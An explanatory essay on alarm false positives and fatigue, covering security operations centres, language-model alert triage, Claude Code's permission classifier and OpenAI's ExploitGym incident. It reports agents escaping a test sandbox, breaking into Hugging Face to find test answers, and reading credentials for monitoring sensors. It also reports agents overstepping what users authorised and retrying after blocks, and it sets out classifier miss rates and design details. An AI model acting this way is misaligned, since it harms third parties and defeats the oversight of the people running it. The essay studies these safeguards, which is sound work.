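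Axelsson wanted at least half the alarms to be real, which requires a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. He noted that nobody had tested how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and other plants. He thought most operators would lose faith in a system long before half its alarms were false. Later evidence is less bleak, since air traffic controllers kept responding when 47% of their alerts were false. An officer with three alarms a day also has time to check them all. At 100 alarms a day and five minutes each, checking would take more than eight hours, so the officer would not have time to check them all and would also lose trust in the system.

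In the tests published by 2000, some detectors came close to Axelsson's target. These included signature detectors, which look for known patterns of attack. Several other systems, including anomaly detectors, had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. Anomaly detectors flag unusual behaviour, so they might catch new kinds of attack. The best signature results came from a simulated network, and Axelsson suspected that its harmless traffic had varied too little to cause many false positives.

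### What counts as one event

Axelsson acknowledged that his ten-record event was a simplification. A larger unit can have a much higher base rate. If the detector instead judges each user's whole day, and intruders use the accounts of two of the 24 users, the base rate rises from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 12. A detector that catches 70% of intrusions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless days would then have a precision of 86%.

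But a false positive rate of 1% is much harder to achieve for a whole day, because a day contains more than 4,000 of Axelsson's events. If the detector flags a day whenever any event in it looks suspicious, and wrongly flags each harmless event with an independent probability of 1 in 100,000, it will wrongly flag about 4% of harmless days. That is still about one false alarm a day. Judging larger units helps only if the detector uses the extra context to judge each case better.

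For the same reason, nobody can compare two products' false positive rates without knowing what each vendor counted. A rate of 0.1% could mean one false alarm per 1,000 log records or one per 1,000 working days.

### Clustered alarms and grouping

Axelsson's formula gives the right average even if alarms come in clusters, but one attack that sets off many alarms can distort that average. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research centre in Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, 1,114 of the centre's 14.4 million alerts came from successful attacks, or about 0.01%. A single break-in through a badly configured database produced 1,101 of them. Without it, only about one alert in a million would have come from a successful attack.

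Security teams can reduce this problem by grouping related alerts into one case. Suppose Axelsson's officer receives 100 false positives a day from ten causes, along with alarms from two intrusions. If software combines the alarms from each cause, the officer sees ten harmless cases and two real ones, and precision rises from 2% to 17%. Grouping raises the effective base rate without changing the detectors. The practitioners Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed also put more trust in alarms that combined evidence from several sources.

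A common version, risk-based alerting, adds up the risk scores of events involving the same user or machine. Henze (2026) tested it on eight datasets in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* The best approaches ranked a randomly chosen real alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone. This is a big improvement, but 92% is less impressive when attacks are rare. If the scores of real and false alerts followed normal curves of equal width, a threshold that removed 99% of false alerts would also remove more than 60% of the real ones.

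*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured how many attacks detectors could find within a fixed number of false positives. It simulated a company with 200 staff and about 415,000 logged events a day. Simple signature rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false positives a day. When limited to 100 false positives a day, they found only 1%. A system that combined weak signals about linked users, machines and programs found 65% of attacks with no more than one false positive a day.

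These are best-case results, because every simulated system kept complete logs that were easy to link. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems found hired attackers' activity within the limit only once. Making the simulated company ten times larger halved the share of attacks found within ten false positives a day. Axelsson had predicted this kind of problem because he expected harmless activity to grow faster than attacks.

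Grouping can also discard information. NCSA's software summarised scans of many computers in a single alert, and Yang and colleagues could initially identify the targeted machine in only 52% of alerts. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) makes the more basic objection that vague detection rules cause much of the unnecessary work. It repeats a description of machine-learning filters as "end of pipe" solutions, which deal with bad alerts only after the rules have produced them. Better rules would prevent those alerts, but somebody has to write and maintain them.

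### Where the base rate comes from

Axelsson had no good data on how often intrusions happened. He called his probabilities subjective and said only that one or two attempts a day did not seem unreasonable.

NCSA's figures suggest that the attack rate depends mainly on whether one counts attempts or successes. Attempts handled by its automatic blocking system produced 3.9 million alerts in about 20 months, more than 6,000 a day. There were 227 successful attacks in 20 years, and only 11 in the four years covered by the alert data.

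Axelsson's conclusion about precision is even stronger if the aim is to find successful intrusions. If his organisation suffered only one every five months, roughly NCSA's recent rate, a detector with one false positive a day would raise about 150 false alarms for each successful intrusion. For half its alarms to be real, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 15 million.

The same data also show why precision isn't the only problem. Four of the 11 successful attacks raised no relevant network alert, and account owners or other people and tools discovered them. A lower false positive rate would not have helped with those four. (NCSA also had alerts from individual computers, which Yang and colleagues could not examine.)

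The centre discovered the other seven attacks through its network monitor, even though almost none of the monitor's alerts pointed to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but it does not rule out alarm fatigue, because the list would not include an attack if analysts had ignored its alerts and nobody had discovered it later.

### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper came from one lead analyst, who added that the team still had to look at every alarm. Estimates varied a lot between workplaces. Of the 20 practitioners who answered a separate survey, one thought 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, and another thought 50 in 200 were.

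Most of these supposed false positives were benign triggers rather than mistakes by the tool. One analyst described a customer that sold drop tables, a type of furniture. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The team couldn't switch the rule off because it might also catch a real attack.

Yang and colleagues later studied the causes of alerts at NCSA. At least 49% were benign triggers and 27% were failed attacks, while 24% remained unexplained. Most of the benign triggers came from security tests by outside firms, failures in the logging software, or outside organisations' websites hosted on the centre's computers. A list of known exceptions could remove many such alerts, but compiling one took the team extensive manual work with two of the centre's analysts.

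This distinction may explain why an earlier interview study found that practitioners did not consider false positives a major problem. An analyst may be tired of checking benign triggers without thinking the tool has made a mistake.

Analysts in some centres are clearly overloaded. Several of the survey's respondents worked in centres with more than 100,000 alerts a day and fewer than 20 analysts. Even 20 analysts each working eight hours a day would have less than six seconds per alert, so they have to filter or ignore most alerts, however much they trust the tools. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which centres ignored 62% of all alerts, but that figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause was overload, fatigue or a deliberate policy.

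The interviews contain better evidence of alarm fatigue. One analyst said he could not have "really high respect" for tools that gave no reason for an alarm. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks said they report almost anything suspicious, even alarms they doubt, because they fear fines or looking incompetent. As a result, many of the alarms their customers receive are false.

However, Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through personal contacts, mostly in Britain and the security industry. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues measured whether analysts missed more attacks after seeing more false positives.

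### Triage by language models

Many companies now want software to assess the alerts. Some systems learn from analysts' earlier decisions. According to *CORTEX* (2025), one called AACT reduces workload with few misses by automatically closing alerts it judges harmless. But such software may also learn the analysts' mistakes. If its designers then use the same decisions to measure misses, they will count an attack that analysts wrongly dismissed as a correct dismissal.

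Language models can instead search the logs and reason about each alert, but their measured miss rates range from almost nothing to more than two-thirds. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested on a set of 100 alerts and recognised every real attack and 46 of the 50 false positives. On another dataset, GPT-5 classified 97% of alerts correctly but missed one of the five real attacks. With so few attacks, its true miss rate could plausibly be from below 1% to about 70%.

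*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The test compared five common ways of organising a model's investigation. All five missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%. The model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, so current models would probably miss fewer.

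The models often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, though it may only mean that the model looked in the wrong place. With one method, the model dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but only 30% when they found some. Asking the model to review its own decision also did more harm than good. With one method, it corrected 16 errors and introduced 79.

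Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges the result. The system needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to an analyst. With the same underlying model, it missed 3.1% of attack alerts and raised about 12 false positives among 1,022 harmless alerts.

The improvement is large, but the researchers had based the design on earlier failures with the same alerts. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning in a single simulated campaign, so they are much less varied than 225 separate attacks would be. Also, 18% of the alerts were real, a far higher share than at most security centres. If only one alert in 1,000 were real and the error rates stayed the same, only about 8% of the alerts passed to analysts would be real.

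Canale also tested language models as a filter after other software had grouped the signals. The models removed 90% of the false positives, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks that reached them. For Axelsson's officer with 100 false positives a day, this filter would raise precision from 2% to between 10% and 12%. Whether that is worth the lost attacks depends on how many the officer would have missed without the filter. In the laboratory searches described earlier, people missed 30% of targets when only 1% of images contained one. An officer who missed attacks at that rate would catch more of them without the filter, as long as there was time to check every alarm.

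Limiting which alerts the model could dismiss worked better. In Canale's complete system, fixed rules sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and Google's Gemini 4 could dismiss only some of the rest. The system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement. In three new simulations, the model dismissed four attacks and the system found 57%. The system found only 17% of attacks of types Canale had not used to tune it.

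### The Target breach

The unanswered alarm described earlier was one of several in the 2013 Target breach. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, gives a timeline based on press reports and expert analyses.

Attackers entered Target's network on 12 November and installed software on its tills to copy customers' card details. Around 28 November, the company's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of its servers. On 30 November the attackers began installing software there to send the stolen data out. Target's newer malware detector, made by FireEye, raised an urgent alert for each installation, and again when the attackers updated the software on 2 and 3 December.

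The thieves began moving data out of Target's network on 2 December. Target's officials testified that they learned of the breach only when the Department of Justice contacted them ten days later. The thieves took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information about up to 70 million customers.

The committee's staff thought Target could have stopped the data leaving if it had acted on the alerts. They suggested that Target's security team might have taken the FireEye alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", but gave no figures for how often it was. The team could also learn little about the danger from the alert's generic name, "malware.binary". Grouping alerts by machine might have helped, since two products had flagged the same server.

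### AI coding agents that look like intruders

AI coding agents have recently become a source of nuisance alarms. *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), from the security company Sophos, presents seven days of data from Sophos customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor set off rules written to catch human intruders.

Sophos counted the machines on which agents had triggered its blocking rules. Rules against stealing passwords and other credentials accounted for 56% of the total, and rules against suspicious ways of running programs for 29%. In one case, an agent decrypted saved browser data, almost certainly to automate a browsing session for its user. In another, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website using a built-in Windows tool, then switched to a different one when Sophos's software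 blocked the first.

This kind of persistence used to help defenders tell a human attacker from a simple script. Now a harmless agent may behave the same way whenever a command fails. Agents set off one rule that was more than five years old and that Sophos had already adjusted to reduce these false positives.

For Axelsson's officer, AI agents would raise the false positive rate without any change to the detector. Suppose the detector catches both daily intrusions and raises one false alarm a day. If ten developers then start using agents that each set off one false alarm a day, precision would fall from 67% to 15%.

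The real effect is probably much smaller so far. Sophos said the shift was "not large yet" and described its data as a first look. It published shares of machines without the counts, so readers can't calculate a false positive rate or precision from them.

Sophos plans to adjust some rules for agents it knows are harmless, but it thinks other rules should keep blocking them because some actions are risky whoever performs them. It also could not show that every blocked action was harmless. In one case, Cursor tried to add a script to the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not confirm why.

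## Approval prompts and the automatic classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, one of the coding agents in Sophos's data, runs commands on a developer's own computer. Its original default settings were deliberately cautious and, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, required the user's approval before every file write and shell command.

Approval prompts work like an alarm with the lowest possible threshold. Every action that requires approval raises a prompt, so the miss rate depends entirely on how well the user assesses what the prompt shows. Precision is very low because most commands are harmless.

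In 2026 Anthropic began replacing the user's approval with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action. It calls this auto mode. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The current documentation, *permission modes*, lists it as the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

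### Users who approve almost everything

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August they accepted 97%. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Anthropic took the contrast as a sign that many people were clicking through the prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, though. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 99% of them. The comparison with plans is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a careful user may reject a harmless plan to get a different approach, and so would reject plans more often than commands.

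Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts had become a nuisance. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off altogether.

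Some of these users may still have been watching the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic study, reports that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted it more often. They may resemble the air traffic controllers who followed the radar without depending on alerts.

Independent surveys suggest that many developers do not review prompts closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than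 those who knew of none (70% against 43%), so awareness of the risk did not seem to make people more careful. The results are self-reported, and the researchers did not intend the sample to be representative.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people looked depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat it as a lasting preference.

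Even an attentive user may not be able to judge a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, a few of which are also among the 80, the prompt gave too little information. Prompts usually show the command rather than what it will do to the user's files, and a short command can start a long script that the user has never read.

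### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured how many dangerous commands people miss by inserting fictional ones, as airports insert fictional threats into X-ray images. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour was under test.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and Anthropic compared it with the classifier's decision on the same command.

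The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
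| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, the two would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers also rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, so the testers would have been a poor backup for the classifier.

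People rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Alarm fatigue could explain this decline, but so could a vigilance decrement or a wish to finish the job. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached the later prompts may have clicked through faster from the start.

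The 17% is arguably more revealing than the decline, because it means that even early in a session, testers approved five out of six dangerous commands. Keeping them as alert as they were at the start would not have prevented most of the misses. They may have already had a habit of approving prompts, or they may not have understood the commands.

They also had little reason to care about mistakes, because they worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk. In that setting, approving everything is a sensible way to finish sooner. A developer connected to a live customer database has much stronger reasons to read the prompt.

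Allowing for chance, the testers' true rate is probably between about 12% and 16%, but the rate among developers working on their own projects could be well outside that range. Anthropic was also testing its own product shortly before making it the default. It did not report how often testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

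People did much better in an experiment with more frequent problems and clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those overreaching actions.

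The higher rate fits the laboratory finding that people miss fewer targets when targets are common. But Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, and the session was too short for much fatigue to build up. The task was different too, since some of the unrequested actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using an AI model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures come from real work, but users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task. The percentages also depend on what gets flagged. If auto mode led to more flags on harmless sessions, its percentage would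 fall even if the number of seriously harmful sessions stayed the same.

In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that the classifier was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment.

### A quick filter and a slower check

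Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows actions that only read information. It normally also allows edits to files in the project folder, which the user can review and undo with version control. The classifier handles nearly everything else, including most shell commands and requests to outside services.

As Anthropic described it in March, the classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block if in doubt, reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and gives a one-word answer. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If the filter blocks the action, the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before giving a final decision.

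Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from both stages so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds the results of earlier actions, which might contain malicious instructions from a web page or file. The classifier therefore judges the agent by its actions, but without some of the facts that would show whether an action is safe.

Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real "overeager" actions and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data. An overeager action is one in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic published percentages, which come to roughly these counts:

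| Error | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong blocks among 10,000 real actions | 850 (8.5%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| Misses among 52 overeager actions | 3 or 4 (6.6%) | 9 (17%) |
| Misses among 1,000 simulated leaks | 18 (1.8%) | 57 (5.7%) |

(No whole number of cases out of 52 gives 6.6%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but its article doesn't explain the figure.)

The second stage can only release actions the filter has stopped, so it cannot reduce misses. It has the same effect as requiring two sensors to react before an alarm sounds. Here it released about 95% of the harmless actions the filter had stopped and about 11% of the overeager ones.

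Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would catch about nine of them and wrongly block about 850 harmless actions, a precision of 1%. Both stages together would catch about eight and wrongly block 40, raising precision to 17%. The second stage would therefore prevent around 810 wrong blocks for each additional dangerous action missed.

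Fifty-two cases are too few to estimate precisely how often the classifier misses dangerous actions. If it missed nine, its true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The simulated leaks give a tighter estimate for one type of harm, and misses among them roughly triple with the second stage, but simulated cases may be easier or harder than real ones.

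The 52 actions were also not a random sample. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also be most likely to miss.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For instance, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier might take that as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

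### Why a wrong block is cheap

Many security centres avoid automatic blocking because it can halt legitimate work, but a mistaken block in Claude Code rarely halts work for long. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The agent can usually find one within the same session, and no person has to assess the alarm. Anthropic says the agent typically needs only a single retry after a false positive.

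This changes where the threshold should be. If a wrong block takes a few seconds of computing time instead of a few minutes of a person's attention, designers can accept many more wrong blocks in exchange for fewer misses. Anthropic could even have used the quick filter alone, which missed far fewer overeager actions.

The agent can retry when it is blocked, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user for approval. With the filter's false positive rate of 8.5%, a session would reach 20 wrong blocks after about 235 reviewed actions on average. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. The lower rate matters most on long tasks, which are the ones people most want to leave unattended.

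Wrong blocks probably come in clusters, because an agent that needs to reach an unfamiliar but legitimate server may try several similar commands. If errors were independent, three wrong blocks in a row would almost never happen at a rate of 0.4%. Anthropic's documentation attributes repeated blocks mostly to missing information about the user's systems, which an administrator can supply.

The limits also make it less likely that a harmful action gets through, because they stop an agent that keeps pursuing a harmful goal, and the classifier could make a mistake on each further attempt. In March, reaching either limit ended the run if no user was present. According to the current documentation, Claude Code refuses the action but lets an unattended agent continue. This avoids losing hours of work to a few wrong blocks, but it weakens the safeguard when nobody is watching.

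In an attended session, approving the action in the prompt switches auto mode back on. Users can also approve a blocked action from a list, or write rules that make chosen commands always ask first. The classifier is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. For these, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a block, though that figure covers both correct and wrong blocks.

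### An outside test with an 81% miss rate

The classifier did far worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026). They gave Claude Code 128 requests in simulated computer systems, such as deleting old files or cancelling a user's stale jobs. The wording and the number of possible targets varied, and fixed rules determined which targets the agent was allowed to change. Another AI model judged each of the agent's 253 attempted changes against those rules. A human checked 50 of the judgements and agreed with 44.

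Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe changes, a miss rate of 81%, and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones, a false positive rate of 19.8%. The miss rate was high partly because the classifier did not review edits to files in the project folder, which made up 93 of the changes.

| Changes | Unsafe changes missed | Safe changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
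| 160 reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits not reviewed | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

Anthropic exempted these edits because a developer can normally inspect and reverse them. That makes sense for source code, but less so for Ji and colleagues' simulations, where files in the folder recorded which jobs were running or which data existed. Most of the unsafe edits came from one type of task, deleting old stored files, which produced 78 of the 115 misses. Without that task, the overall miss rate would have been 64%.

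So the exemption explains only a small part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17%. The rest comes mainly from the difficulty of the requests. Ji and colleagues deliberately made permitted and forbidden targets hard to tell apart, so a job the user owned might differ from a colleague's by one letter in its name. The classifier received the command but not the earlier results that might have shown who owned what. It also seemed more likely to flag commands that affected many things at once than a precise command aimed at the wrong target, though the mix of tasks may explain some of that pattern.

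Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's, since Anthropic's test used accidental overreach from everyday work and theirs was a stress test. That is fair, but the requests in the stress test were ordinary. Anthropic's March article gave vague requests to clean up branches (separate lines of work on a project) and to cancel a job as examples of what the classifier was designed to catch. In the stress test, the classifier missed 17 of 22 unsafe changes in branch cleanup and 17 of 32 in job cancellation.

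The false positive rate also needs careful interpretation, because when the classifier blocked a legitimate command to restart a service, the agent often tried again, and each further block counted as another false positive. The rate rose from 9.2% for low-impact systems to 34.8% for high-impact ones, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. The classifier evidently blocked commands more readily on high-impact systems without getting much better at distinguishing permitted targets from forbidden ones.

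These results are for one model, with one run per request, in April 2026. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, found that the classifier's miss rate on simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7% after changes of this kind.

A later test also suggests that better information helps more than greater strictness. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so their results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's own model. Of 682 tasks with a risk of harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when an agent ran without any approval. Of 102 tasks where the harm was hidden in a program the agent had been asked to run,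 the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Auto mode also blocked the agent in 3.9% of matching tasks where the program was harmless.

They then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the same model what changed. Harm on the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and wrong blocks on the harmless versions fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. Like video of the moment an alarm tripped, the report of what changed improved assessment without a change in threshold. However, an isolated copy can't safely reproduce everything a command might do to outside systems.

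### Keeping people for high-stakes changes

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checked every action carefully. It intended the classifier for people who had switched the prompts off, and for tasks where careful checking wasn't worth the trouble.

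This advice is compatible with the experiment in which people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, because that experiment measured people working through a stream of mostly harmless prompts. If users require approval for only a few commands, such as those that change a live database, they will have fewer prompts to read and more reason to read each one. This could plausibly improve human review, though Anthropic's experiment did not test it.

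Prompting people about the right actions may not be enough, however. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to a person. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants still approved 46% of them. People who had set their own rules in advance did no better. They mostly told the agent to ask them each time, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about.

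Developers are not necessarily more careful when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action in the survey, they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did.

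## OpenAI's alarms before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's security staff had to decide whether alarms set off by AI agents during a test were serious enough to stop it. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. In July, some of the agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI discovered the agents' role only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

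Most public information about the alarms comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also studied the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three alarms in OpenAI's account sounded on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, so all three fell outside that review.

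### What staff did about each alarm

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using a shared software server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The sensor worked, and staff correctly identified what had set it off but judged the cause acceptable. OpenAI does not explain why. The most likely reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like intruders, so an alarm from such a test looks benign, much as hammering at Y-12 sounded like maintenance to the guards. But identifying the run that caused the alarm did not establish whether the agents had gone beyond their task. The agents had already gained administrator access to the shared server the day before,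 which responders apparently did not discover until July.

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the server unavailable. An alarm followed on 5 July, and this time responders found signs that someone had taken over the server with administrator rights. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server with tighter controls and told the software's developer about the flaw. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

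Staff responded seriously, but they focused on the server and let similar agents return to the same tests. The leaders of the response did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. Yet in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, and OpenAI says responders had linked the June alarm to the same kind of messages. This information did not reach the people who decided whether to resume the tests.

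OpenAI records no alarm between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the entire break-in. It already had monitors that read agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before acting. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI had not run those monitors on these evaluations and had concentrated them on its internal coding agents and many of its main training runs. On 9 July, network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent later found another way. OpenAI mentions no alarm from the blocked attempt.

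Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data had been affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity by accounts linked to the shared server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the agents to the break-in.

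The delay on 19 July mattered even though the break-in at Hugging Face was over. From 14:43, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. By 16:48 they had also taken control of a machine outside their test environment and created an administrator account.

| Date | What happened | What staff did | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
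| Late May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Did not get word to the leaders of the July response | Poor escalation |
| 27 June | Alarm about network activity | Let the run continue | Alarm assessed and judged acceptable |
| 5 July | Alarm after an outage | Repaired the server and resumed testing | Alarm assessed, but response incomplete |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Nothing | No alarm |
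| 19 July | Alarm about account activity | Stopped the runs | Alarm acted on, but too late for Hugging Face |

*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, points to missed warning signs and gaps in monitoring and governance. The label "incident response failure" fits the decisions of 27 June and 5 July well, but fits the following week less well because staff had no alarm to respond to.

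It is also uncertain how much an earlier response would have achieved. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* claims more in its headline than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and changed this to "should have" in the blog post. Neither wording means that the response would have prevented the break-in. When staff responded on 5 July, agents were back on the internet within three days. Stopping the evaluation permanently on 27 June would have kept those agents away from Hugging Face, but a partial repair might only have delayed them.

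### Why alarm fatigue remains unproven

OpenAI did not say in its technical report how many alarms there were. The alarm of 27 June could have been the only one that week or one of hundreds, and readers can't tell how often earlier hacking tests had set off the same tool. Alarm fatigue is therefore possible, but nothing published shows that it happened.

If ExploitGym had already produced 50 similar alarms and none had needed action, the staff's decision on the 51st would suggest they had learned to distrust them, and fewer false positives might have helped. If this was the first such alarm, the staff misjudged what they had found and needed clearer rules about what agents in a hacking test may do. Responders investigated and found the source, which counts somewhat against fatigue but doesn't rule it out, because tired or sceptical people can also investigate an alarm and accept the first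 harmless explanation.

OpenAI did not publish any statements from the staff. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the technical report for containing essentially no reasoning from employees. As a result, nobody outside the company can tell whether on-call staff considered stopping the run and decided against it, or never thought of it as a serious option.

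Thin staffing is another possible cause. All three alarms came on weekends, the second during the Independence Day holiday. The 19 July alarm sounded at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Thin staffing at that hour could explain much of the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs, though OpenAI does not give this explanation and some responders may have been working elsewhere.

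### The pause-unless-cleared rule

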